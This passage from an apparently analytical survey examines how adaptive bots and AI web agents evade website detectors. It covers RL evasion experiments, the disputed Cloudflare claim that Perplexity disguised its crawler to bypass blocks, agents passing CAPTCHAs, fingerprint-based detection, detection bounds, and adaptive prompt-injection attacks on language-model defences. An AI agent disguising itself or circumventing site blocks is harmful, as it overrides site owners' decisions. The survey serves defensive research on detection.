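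The effect varied by agent when measured by survival rate, the share of episodes an agent finished without being flagged. Two of the engagement-seeking agents did worse by 5 and 11 percentage points, but the one that had begun with engagement training did 2 points better. Agents could also learn to pursue both goals. One that had begun with evasion training lost only 3 points of its 32-point gain in survival when it also sought engagement, and its posts attracted about 11 more predicted reactions each. A model predicted the reactions in all these tests, so real readers might have responded differently.

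A web bot may face a similar conflict because browsing at a human pace slows it down, though its operator could split the work among many IP addresses. It may therefore help a detector to look for behaviour that the bot can't easily avoid while doing its task.

### When the attacker gains new actions

Training against many opponents helps less if a new opponent can do something none of them could. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated company network. The attacker starts on an employee's computer and tries to reach and disrupt an important server. The defender can inspect machines, set up decoys, remove malicious software or restore a machine to a safe state, which interrupts its users.

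Two defenders had completely stopped the standard scripted attackers. Potteiger and colleagues then gave the attacker two new actions. It could flood a machine with traffic as a distraction, and it could break in with a method that the defender's monitoring detected 10% of the time instead of 95%. They trained new attackers with PPO, rewarding them for each stage of the attack they completed.

The best learned attacker disrupted the server in 73% of time steps. Attackers did not always need new actions, though. The defender that had won the original competition lost control of the server in 66% of time steps against a learned attacker limited to the old actions. It had been strong against two particular scripts, but not against other ways of using those same actions. The reward also mattered, since attackers trained on the simulation's original reward disrupted the server in at most 24% of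 time steps.

The researchers then retrained the other defender against both the new attackers and the old scripts. The new attackers' success rate fell from 43–71% to 0–8%. The old scripts still failed completely, although the defender incurred somewhat larger penalties in stopping them than before. As in the influence-campaign study, keeping old opponents in training seems to have prevented the defender from forgetting them. But Potteiger and colleagues did not train another attacker against the improved defender, so the result does not show whether it would resist attackers trained to beat it.

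### Can people spot bots that have learned to evade a detector?

A bot that learns to evade software may still look odd to a person. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, using a mock social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bot accounts. Four reinforcement-learning agents each controlled 20 bots, deciding when to post, like or follow. The agents could also activate reserve accounts when the site's detector suspended others. They were rewarded for gaining followers and changing opinions, and penalized for suspensions. They had trained in a simulation to avoid an automatic detector, not people.

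Of the 225 people recruited, 86 participated actively over five days. Each day they could report accounts they suspected, but nobody told them whether they were right, and they did not measurably improve. La Gatta and colleagues combined the reports, giving more weight to people whose reports had been more accurate. The combined reports had a precision of 67.2% and a recall of 51.3%.

The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test on the 80 bots and the 86 active participants. If that was the test set, the group caught 41 bots and wrongly flagged 20 people, a false positive rate of 23%. The group found some bots that the software missed, and the two agreed on little more than half of accounts at best. Repeated reports were more reliable than single ones. Of the accounts with one report, 47% were bots, compared with 86% of those with exactly four, although only seven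 accounts had that many.

Existing detectors did poorly on these bots until the researchers retrained them on labelled accounts from the experiment. The most accurate combination of models then had a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 67.5%. Adding the human reports raised precision to 87.1% and left recall unchanged. Both versions caught 54 bots, but the human reports reduced the number of people wrongly flagged from 11 to 8. This improvement is useful, but it depends on only three accounts. The reported best F1 score, 80.1% for another combination, can't be right, because that combination's precision of 74.1% and recall of 74.6% give about 74%.

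Human reports may be more useful than a detector's own decisions as labels for retraining. When the detectors learned from their own confident decisions, their F1 scores improved by at most 2.9% and fell by as much as 6.8%. Human reports raised one detector's score by 20% on the fourth day, though they had lowered it on the two days before. A site would find this harder to reproduce, since the researchers used the true labels to weight each person's reports. The site would have to check a sample of reports itself to learn whom to trust.

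On most websites, visitors can't see one another's sessions, so they can't report crawlers. The site's own staff would have to review suspicious sessions.

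## What do websites face now, and how do their defences adapt?

In most of the experiments so far, every visitor was either a person or a bot pretending to be one. Real websites also get bots that identify themselves as bots.

### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

Fayolle and colleagues divide the bots that serve large language models into three groups. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collect pages in bulk for future models. Fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, retrieve a page when someone asks a chatbot about it. Web agents operate a browser to carry out a task, such as booking a train ticket.

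Web agents most resemble the bots in the experiments, because they run a page's code, click and type. Many crawlers and fetchers only download the page. Fayolle and colleagues found that the ordinary chat versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity typically sent requests as simple as those of a basic download tool. They left these versions out of their main tests because they were trivial to detect. Agents are harder to detect but cost more to run, since each needs a full browser and an advanced model.

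In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. He had not expected this until late 2027. Cloudflare can observe traffic to many websites, as 22.7% used its services in May 2026, but these sites are not a random sample, and Cloudflare can count only the automated requests that its detector recognises. Prince's statement also does not separate training crawlers from fetchers and agents.

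Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells defences against bots, and in March 2026 it released its own crawler, which can copy an entire website in response to one request. Some publishers could not block it at first, according to Digiday's *Cloudflare's compliant crawler highlights tension*. Cloudflare apologised for the launch and said it had fixed the problem.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

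In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler to access sites that had refused it. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) reports that customers complained Perplexity could still read their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers.

To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed. It added a robots.txt file disallowing all bots and firewall rules blocking Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers about their content.

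According to Cloudflare, Perplexity responded to a block by sending requests disguised as Chrome on a Mac. They came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range, which changed when a site refused them. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day under Perplexity's declared name and 3 to 6 million from the disguised crawler. Cloudflare tested ChatGPT in the same way, and its fetcher read the robots.txt file and stopped. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

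Perplexity denied the charge. Its spokesperson called the post a "sales pitch" and said that the post's screenshots showed no content had been accessed and that the bot was not Perplexity's, CyberScoop reported. The company later said that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. It said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. Perplexity also argued that Cloudflare could not tell helpful assistants from harmful bots and so risked blocking legitimate requests from users, Montti reported for Search Engine Journal.

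If Perplexity's figure is right, the company accounted for at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic that Cloudflare counted. But this would not explain how Perplexity could describe the test sites. Describing them would have taken only a few requests, so both companies could be partly right if Perplexity made disguised requests, but far fewer than Cloudflare believed. Cloudflare says it identified the crawler with machine learning and network signals, but it does not explain how it ruled out other BrowserBase customers as the source of the traffic.

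The disguise was also simple enough not to need reinforcement learning. A fixed instruction to retry under another name and address would produce the behaviour Cloudflare describes. Cloudflare says that its detector scored all the disguised requests as automated and that none passed its challenges. If so, the disguise worked mainly on sites that had blocked Perplexity by name but did not block or challenge other suspected bots.

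### Does a shopping agent need the shop's permission?

A second dispute concerned Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose AI agent can log in to a user's shopping account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026, a federal judge barred Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found that Comet probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet*.

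An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Comet's agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity and receives instructions back. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court held that, for the purposes of the federal anti-hacking law, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the court limited this conclusion to the evidence before it.

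The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eslinger reported on 1 December that a judge had cut some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about iPhones and iPads to proceed (*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

Mondaq suggests that sites may now have to rely more on their terms of service and technical measures. To apply a technical measure, a site must first recognise the agent, which is difficult when the agent works inside a customer's browser and uses the customer's internet address.

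### Recognising a bot and refusing it

Cloudflare used to admit every verified bot by default. Under rules it announced in July 2026, verification only confirms who operates a bot, and access depends on whether the bot is there for search, AI training or as a user's agent. From 15 September, new sites by default admit search crawlers but block training crawlers and agents on pages with adverts, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026).

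Some crawlers do more than one of these jobs. Googlebot collects pages for both Google's search results and its AI products. Under the July plan, a site that refused AI training would also have blocked Googlebot and Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers. Cloudflare has argued that publishers cannot realistically block Googlebot. On 15 September, it announced new controls meant to let sites refuse AI training and stay in search results. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the controls as part of a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

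The default block on agents also covers fetchers that retrieve a page for a chatbot user, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*. This gives agents a reason to pass for people, since the default settings block them from pages with adverts if they identify themselves. Even a perfect detector would only stop them from doing so, without removing the incentive.

### How well can a site recognise a web agent?

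In January and February 2026, Fayolle and colleagues sent six web agents to websites they had built. OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and Crawl4AI ran on the researchers' own computers. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern ran in the cloud, and BrowserUse ran in both places. One site had no defences, and nine others each had a different defence or combination, including robots.txt, reCAPTCHA v3, a visible CAPTCHA, proof of work and Cloudflare's free tools. To succeed, an agent had to fill in a form and submit a code that changed with every page load.

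OpenClaw got past every defence. Claude for Chrome did the same with one language model, but with another it found where to click on the visible CAPTCHA and didn't manage to click there. ChatGPT Agent solved that CAPTCHA but got stuck at Cloudflare's Turnstile check.

The researchers also instructed the agents to change their behaviour if a site blocked them, but this did not improve the overall success rate. An agent that improvises during one visit has far less to learn from than a bot trained over thousands, so the result is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning. It does show that telling a capable agent to adapt will not necessarily get it past a block.

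Ordinary automation tools, including Selenium, passed reCAPTCHA v3 in these tests, but Selenium always scored low in the 2019 study. The two studies used different computers and measures of success, so it is unclear whether reCAPTCHA had become easier to pass.

The defences let many agents through, but the agents still left enough evidence to tell them apart. Fayolle and colleagues recorded each visitor's internet address, the opening message of its encrypted connection, and its browser fingerprint. They trained a random forest on 80% of 1,370 visits and used it to identify whether a person or a particular tool had made each of the remaining visits. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

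| Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Internet address and network | 59.6% |
| Connection greeting | 45.4% |
| Address and greeting together | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

Agents running on the researchers' computers had the same internet address as the human visits. They often had the same greeting too, because they used the same kinds of browser. Cloud agents were easier to identify, and ChatGPT Agent could be recognised every time from its greeting alone.

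The browser fingerprint exposed most of the others. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, while Skyvern reported 32 cores and was the only tool to use Microsoft Edge. Crawl4AI gave an outdated browser version in one place and the real one in another. BrowserUse refused most permission requests, such as those for access to sensors. Using fingerprints alone, the classifier confused only BrowserUse's ordinary cloud mode and its stealth mode, which looked almost identical.

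Stealth modes often made agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile with its normal settings but failed both in stealth mode, which altered browser properties and introduced inconsistencies. BrowserUse's stealth mode connected from data centres, and a reputation service flagged 98% of its IP addresses as abusive, compared with 2% in its ordinary cloud mode.

Most of these clues are static features, so a bot that learns only new behaviour cannot remove them. Its operator could remove a clue after finding out about it.

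The 99.3% accuracy probably overstates how well this classifier would work on a real site. All the human visits came from the researchers, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux computers. Repeated visits from the same set-ups appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier may have learned to recognise particular machines. The study therefore gives no useful estimate of how many ordinary visitors the classifier would wrongly flag, or how it would handle an unfamiliar agent. Several tools also changed noticeably during the four months of the study.

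According to Fayolle and colleagues, an earlier study by Wang and colleagues suggested that behaviour reveals web agents more reliably than browser fingerprints do. In a November 2026 stress test, coordinated changes let an agent reach 89% of pages, but the timing between its actions remained a usable signal.

### A detector that keeps retraining

Tools that change within months are a problem for a detector updated only a few times a year. In August 2026, Cloudflare responded by launching a system that updates itself continuously. Pope, in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, assumes that a determined attacker will eventually get through any fixed defence, so the aim is to make each success short-lived and expensive.

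Only the first of three planned parts was available at launch. It uses live traffic to continuously retrain the machine-learning model behind Cloudflare's bot score. The model's inputs include the messages that open a connection, the results of challenges, and behaviour over a session. It analyses traffic over several lengths of time at once, because a sudden burst of requests shows up within a short period, but a password-testing attack spread over thousands of addresses may show up only over a longer one. Enterprise customers receive the new models if they have automatic updates on.

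Before Cloudflare releases a new model, it runs the model in shadow mode. The new model scores the same live traffic as the current one, but its scores do not affect any visitor. Cloudflare compares the two models on measures such as how often visitors solve challenges, and does not release the new one if it would score real people worse.

This is a sensible check for false positives. It also measures how well the new model recovers detection of current bots, but not how well it resists bots that adapt to it, because the bots in live traffic have had no chance to respond. Cloudflare would learn how well the model resists them only after release, when it could also retrain the model again.

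Retraining on live traffic also needs reliable labels. Pope mentions labelled traffic and challenge results but does not explain how Cloudflare decides which visitors were bots. Challenge results are becoming less reliable as labels. If agents such as OpenClaw solve a challenge and the system takes that as a sign of a person, their behaviour could be labelled human in the training data.

### Rules that are meant to expire

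The second part, which Cloudflare had announced but not launched, would create what Pope calls disposable rules. Software would search recent traffic for combinations of signals that separate a new attack from real visitors, such as network signals that do not match the browser's claimed name. Each rule would target one attack. Cloudflare would test the rule on recent traffic, introduce it gradually and withdraw it after a random interval, but would keep a record of the attack in case it returned.

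The purpose is to give the attacker poor feedback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bot can open pages in order A or order B and passes 90% of the time with either. A rule against order A cuts the success rate for that order to 10%. If the rule is always on, the operator needs only a handful of visits to see that order A no longer works.

If the rule is on for a random quarter of visits, bots using order A get through 70% of the time on average, instead of 10%. The operator now needs about 60 visits with each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the orders at the usual 5% significance level, but the site lets in many more bots that use order A. A site would probably need several overlapping rules to slow the bot's learning without letting in so many. It would also have to switch them often, because an operator who makes dozens of visits while a rule is on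 could notice the run of failures.

The engine can also recognise a bot without visibly reacting, so that the bot's operator does not learn which signal revealed it. This protects the signal, but the bot may complete its task.

A statistical model can be deterministic. If nobody retrains it, it will usually give the same score to the same input, and an attacker can learn from those scores. Pope calls the system non-deterministic because it makes a statistical judgement from many signals, but any unpredictability would have to come from changes to its models and rules.

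The third planned part would learn from mistakes, including cases where customers report that the system misjudged a real visitor. These reports could provide some of the labels that websites usually lack, but only for errors that customers hear about.

Pope describes a plausible design for an adapting detector but does not report how many bots Adaptive Intelligence stopped, how many people it wrongly flagged or how much it raised attackers' costs. The announcement includes no independent test either.

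### Is anyone using reinforcement learning in production?

There is very little first-hand evidence here, and Pope does not mention reinforcement learning. Supervised learning could handle the continuous retraining, with new examples added as they arrive. A system could use reinforcement learning to choose which rule to deploy or when to withdraw it, but Pope says only that the intervals would be random.

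There is slightly more evidence of automated adaptation by bot operators than by websites. Pope writes that some advanced attackers have built tools that partly automate studying a detection rule and getting around it. He does not say how the tools work, and his description would fit a program that tries a list of alternatives as well as it would fit a learning agent. Cloudflare reports only that Perplexity changed its identity after being blocked.

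Researchers built the reinforcement-learning bots and detectors in the experiments. Their results show what such systems can do under particular conditions, but not how many bot operators or websites use them. Both operators and websites also have reasons to keep their methods secret.

### Who pays when the detector is wrong?

Cloudflare analyses more than a trillion requests a day, so even a very low error rate can affect many people. If half of those requests came from people, a false positive rate of 0.01%, which DataDome advertises for its own detector, would wrongly flag about 50 million human requests a day. The number of people affected would be smaller, since loading one page can take many requests.

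These errors would affect some people more than others. Someone who uses privacy tools may refuse permissions or hide their browser's version, as some agents in the fingerprinting study did. The study's only human visitors were its own researchers, so it cannot show how often a classifier would confuse privacy-tool users with agents. People who navigate by voice or with a screen reader are more at risk from behavioural checks. Precursor, another Cloudflare product, runs such checks throughout a visit, looking for human timing and movement, and supplies evidence to Adaptive Intelligence.

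Shadow testing could miss harm to such groups. If a new model improves the scores of most visitors but gives worse scores to the few who use screen readers, the average may still improve. To notice this, a site would need separate results for screen reader users, whom it often cannot identify. Fayolle and colleagues found that combined defences stopped most automated tools, but also warned that a series of CAPTCHAs could make a site much harder for people to use.

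Researchers and web archives have a different problem, because their crawlers really are bots. In the fingerprinting study, one of Cloudflare's free tools let basic scrapers through even though they identified themselves as automated. The tool blocked only traffic from known data centres, and the scrapers had connected from a university. An archive that rents servers in a data centre could therefore be blocked, while a less careful scraper gets through by using a more trusted address.

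A site may also refuse a visitor it has identified correctly. In its 2025 post about Perplexity, Cloudflare listed making websites more accessible as a legitimate purpose for a bot. Yet unless a site's owner had changed the setting, the defaults introduced a year later would block an agent on pages with adverts, even if its user relied on it because they could not use a mouse. A more accurate detector would not help this person, because it would only apply the block more consistently.

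## How far can any detector hold out against an opponent that adapts?

A detector can use only the differences between bots and people that show up in its evidence. If a bot produced the same evidence as people, with the same frequencies, no detector could do better than guessing. Few bots are that good, but a simple inequality limits how well even the best possible detector can do against one that comes close.

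### A limit on every detector

Suppose a site records only how fast visitors read, with these invented frequencies:

| | People | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 40% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% |
| Fast | 10% | 30% |

If the detector flags medium and fast readers, it catches 60% of bots and wrongly flags 30% of people, a difference of 30 percentage points. No other choice of behaviours to flag gives a bigger difference, because this one includes every behaviour that is more common among bots and none that is more common among people.

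This biggest possible difference is the total variation distance, or TV. If B is any set of behaviours, then

TV = largest value, over all sets B, of | P(bot behaves as in B) − P(person behaves as in B) |

TV is 0 when bots and people behave identically and 1 when their behaviour never overlaps. When B is the set of behaviours that a detector flags, the first probability is the detector's recall and the second is its false positive rate. Therefore

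recall − false positive rate ≤ TV

A detector that sometimes flags at random can't do better, because its results are an average over fixed choices of B.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this inequality to argue that AI-written text will become harder to detect as language models improve. The inequality also applies to web sessions. For a detector to catch 90% of bots with a false positive rate of 1%, the TV between human and bot sessions must be at least 0.89.

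Even the best detector may fall well short of the limit at a particular false positive rate. In the table, TV is 0.3, so the inequality allows a recall of up to 31% at a false positive rate of 1%. But the best detector at that rate flags one fast reader in ten, which catches only 3% of bots.

The TV distance also depends on what the site measures. If a bot moves its mouse like a person but its browser reports an impossible screen size, the distance is small for mouse movement and large for browser fingerprints. Collecting more data can never reduce the distance, although a badly trained detector may make poor use of the extra data.

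Total variation distance (TV) is difficult to measure because there are so many possible behaviours. Sadasivan and colleagues had the same problem with text, so they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of sequences of words. By this rough measure, text from larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to human writing.

### Why linked sessions make a bot easier to catch

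A site may be able to link several sessions to the same visitor, for example because they used the same account. Small differences between bot and human behavior then add up across those sessions. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) made this argument about text in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replying to Sadasivan and colleagues. They pointed out that someone checking a social media account can usually read many of its posts.

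A second measure, the Hellinger affinity (ρ), shows how quickly the differences add up. To calculate it, we multiply each possible behaviour's probability among people by its probability among bots, take the square root of each product, and add the results. The affinity is 1 when the two groups behave identically and 0 when they have no behaviours in common. In the reading-speed example it is about 0.95.

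Affinity is useful because the affinity of n independent sessions is simply ρⁿ. Chatterjee (2017), in *A general method for lower bounds on fluctuations of random variables*, proves this rule and the upper limit below, and Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give both limits:

1 − ρⁿ ≤ TV over n sessions ≤ √(1 − ρ²ⁿ)

Suppose a bot is a good imitator, with an affinity of 0.99 per session.

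| Linked sessions | TV is at least | TV is at most | Highest possible recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.141 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.427 | 44% |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.796 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.931 | 94% |
| 500 | 0.993 | nearly 1 | nearly 100% |

With one session, no detector can catch more than about 15% of these bots at a 1% false positive rate. With 500 sessions and no change in the bot's behavior, the best detector's false positive rate and miss rate add up to less than 0.7%.

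Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on text. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 73% to 97% when it classified two passages from the same source together instead of one. If its scores followed a normal distribution, adding a second independent passage would raise the AUC only to about 81%, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

One claim is that the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between bot and human behavior. This is too pessimistic in some cases, because a rare but certain giveaway helps a detector much more than a slight difference in habits with the same TV. Suppose 1% of a bot's sessions include something that no person's browser ever does. TV is 0.01 for one session and reaches 0.99 after 459. If the bot instead clicks the top link on 51% of visits and people do so on 50%, TV is again 0.01 for one session, but it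 takes about 66,000 sessions to reach 0.99.

### What the calculation assumes

The figures for 500 sessions are calculated for a detector that has the exact frequency of each behaviour among people and among bots. A real detector has to estimate these frequencies from limited and partly mislabelled data, and the bot may change its behaviour before the estimates are accurate.

The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent, but a person's habits carry over from one session to the next. Suppose each person always reads at their own fixed speed. If each bot account picks one speed at random from the human distribution and keeps to it, a detector learns no more about the account's reading speed from 500 sessions than from one. A bot that picked a new speed for every session would stand out, because no person varies that much. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent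 samples and found that a detector may need more samples in that case.

Finally, the site has to link the right sessions. Cookies are easy to delete, and many people can share an internet address. An account is more reliable, but it may belong to a person who sometimes lets an AI agent use it. A site that links sessions more aggressively also collects more information about its human visitors, most of whom have done nothing suspicious.

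### The price of looking human

The bot's operator can respond by using each identity for fewer sessions. An identity is whatever the site uses to link visits, such as an account or a combination of browser and IP address. Spreading sessions across more identities makes the bot harder to catch, but identities cost money.

Keeping to a human pace is also expensive because it takes many identities. At one page every 30 seconds, an identity reads 2,880 pages a day, so an operator who wants a million pages a day needs about 347 identities. Even these would look odd, because nobody reads day and night. If each identity browses for only three hours a day, the operator needs about 2,800.

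Now suppose each identity costs 50 cents and a session lasts 20 pages. If the site needs 500 sessions to recognise a bot, each identity collects 10,000 pages before the site blocks it, and a million pages cost $50 in identities. If the site needs only 10 sessions, each identity collects 200 pages, and the same million cost $2,500. In general,

cost per page = cost of an identity / pages it collects before a block

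The second detector raises the crawler's cost from 0.005 cents a page to 0.25 cents, which makes crawling unprofitable if each page is worth 0.1 cents. Every bot still gets some pages, so a test that counted only successful page loads might suggest that neither detector works. Cloudflare's Adaptive Intelligence similarly aims to make crawling unprofitable.

The same defence does little against a bot that needs only one success. If identities cost 50 cents each and only one in ten gets through, a scalper spends about $5 on identities to make $50 reselling a ticket. A ticket shop may do better to make identities harder to obtain, for example by selling only to accounts at least a month old, although that would also turn away new customers.

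A defender can therefore succeed without catching most bots, by making each task take more time and resources. To measure this, a study would have to report how many identities, visits and hours an attacker used per completed task. Most of the experiments with learning bots report only the evasion rate.

### Classifiers whose subjects respond

Machine learning researchers have studied how to choose a classifier when the people or programs it labels will change their behaviour in response. Their models differ in who moves first and what each side knows.

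*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a spammer trying to get messages past an ordinary spam filter. The spammer knows how the filter works and makes whichever changes take the least effort. The defender predicts those changes and builds a new filter that accounts for them. In tests on spam, the new filter greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way.

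The model describes only one round of response, but a web bot can retrain against the new detector. The model also assumes that the attacker has perfect knowledge, which Lowd and Meek (2005) called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it, which is closer to the position of a bot that sees only verdicts.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower, who can see it, responds. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) made the leader a defender who chooses a classifier, and the follower a spammer who alters messages to suit it. Their main result turns the defender's choice into an optimisation problem that a computer can work on. According to *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), Brückner and Scheffer concentrated on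 linear classifiers and on a cost function that rises with the square of the change, so doubling the change quadruples its value.

Costs on the web seldom follow this pattern. A bot can replace its user-agent string with a completely different one for free. A slightly different internet address may cost as much as one on another continent.

Hardt and colleagues also have the defender move first, by publishing a classifier. Each subject may then alter its features at a cost known to both sides. Acceptance is worth 1 to the subject and rejection −1, so a subject that would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by being accepted. It alters its features only if it can gain acceptance at a cost of less than 2.

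For example, suppose bots naturally spend 2 seconds on a page, each extra second lowers their payoff by 0.1, and people spend at least 15 seconds. A site that ignored how bots would respond might require 10 seconds. Bots would then stay 8 seconds longer, losing 0.8, and all of them would pass. If the site required 22 seconds, a bot would lose 2 by staying long enough to pass, which would leave it no better off. But people who read a page in 15 seconds would have to wait another 7.

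The main result concerns "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is a value for the destination minus a value for the starting point, or zero if the difference is negative. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for such costs that comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that the best classifier for these costs is always a threshold. For more general costs, finding a nearly optimal classifier can be computationally intractable.

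They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier even when reviewers altered their posts only slightly and the researchers misjudged how hard the posts were to alter. In one of their examples, a spammer can easily reword a message but can't remove the link to a malicious site without defeating the message's purpose. A bot detector should likewise give more weight to behaviour that a bot can't change without failing at its task, such as requesting a huge number of product pages.

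The model makes three assumptions that cause problems for bot detection: the site knows what each change costs the bot, the site publishes its rule, and subjects pay again every time they change. An operator may spend a month writing software that imitates human timing and then use it on a million visits for almost nothing. The cost that matters to the operator is the cost of the next improvement, which the site can't observe. Websites also keep their detectors secret, though Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a robust defence, since outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions.

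Later work allows repeated play. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the defender proposes a new classifier in each round and learns from how the subjects respond. The paper measures success by Stackelberg regret, which compares the defender's losses with those the best single classifier in hindsight would have had, given how subjects would have responded to it. If this regret shrinks towards zero and the subjects come from an unchanging population, play approaches the Stackelberg solution. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) also assumes known costs and subjects who give their best response each time. These guarantees don't cover the two learners that kept circling in the earlier worked game, because a learning bot may take thousands of visits to find a good response, and the detector may have changed again by then.

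People who aren't trying to deceive anyone may also have to change their behavior. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures the burden a classifier places on the people it should accept, and warns that some groups can adapt more easily than others. In the reading-speed example, a fast reader can wait, but a screen-reader user can't supply missing mouse movement.

### How to test a detector against an attacker who adapts

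The Stackelberg models imply that, in testing, the attacker should move after the defender. Researchers who study altered images have spent years learning to do this properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works. If the defence then changes, testing it requires a new attack. The paper compares the final attack to the unseen test data that researchers use to evaluate an ordinary classifier.

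The same paper recommends trying many attacks on each example and counting the defence as beaten if any of them succeeds. Suppose three bots each try the same 100 tasks on a website and complete 40. The average is 40%, but together they might complete 90 if they succeed on mostly different tasks. An operator who owns all three can try each in turn, so 90% is the better estimate of the risk, as long as failed attempts don't alert the site.

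Strong adaptive attacks are hard to design. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. In one case, the designers' adaptive attack had done little better than one that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, since an attacker who knows about a defence should nearly always do much better than one who doesn't. They traced the problem to the attack's design, which averaged the results of several weak attacks.

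The same warning applies when a bot trains against a new detector and does no better than the old bot. The researchers would have to try other learning algorithms, more visits or a different reward before they could attribute the bot's failure to improve to the detector.

More recent tests of language models also suggest that defences often fail against attackers who adapt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google, 2025) examines attacks that hide instructions in material an AI system reads. It reports that many academic evaluations used attacks that did not adapt, which can make a defence look safer than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 language model defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

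These studies used a fixed defence, but a website can change its detector during an attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore distinguish between an "adapted" attack, which someone designs with the defence in mind and then leaves unchanged, and an "adaptive" one, which keeps adjusting during use. A good test of a bot detector would include both. Freezing the detector and training new bots from scratch would show how many weaknesses remain. Letting both sides keep updating would show how long each weakness lasts and how hard it is for the bot's operator to find another. In both tests, researchers would need to set the number of visits and identities in advance and measure false positives on people whose data was not used in training.

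### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak opponents

The board game Go provides an unusually clear test of retraining. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat it. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level, and more than 99% when it did not search ahead.

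Even amateurs could beat the programs that were trained to defeat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. These programs won by leading KataGo into positions that it misjudged, especially those in which its stones formed a ring. The same strategy beat other superhuman programs that the attackers had never trained against, and human experts could learn to use it.

KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training, but the retrained program still had the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on positions chosen by hand, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

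This supports the distinction between recovering from an old attack and resisting a new one. It also suggests that a detector can perform very well on typical visitors and still have a weakness that a much less capable bot could exploit. Repeated retraining did not fix the problem even in Go, where developers can generate millions of games and always know who won. A website has fewer examples and much less reliable labels.

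In some ways, a website has an easier task than the Go program KataGo. KataGo's attackers could play as many practice games as their computing power allowed, and the program did not change while they trained. A bot that practises on a live site uses up identities and may reveal its methods. KataGo also can't change the rules or look beyond the board, whereas a site can start checking a new kind of evidence, ask for a second login step or limit how much any visitor can buy. KataGo fails completely if it loses a single game, but a site can often tolerate a few successful bots. The Go results are therefore strong evidence that retraining leaves weaknesses behind, but they are a weak guide to how often a web bot could find and use them.

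### Letting bots prove who they are

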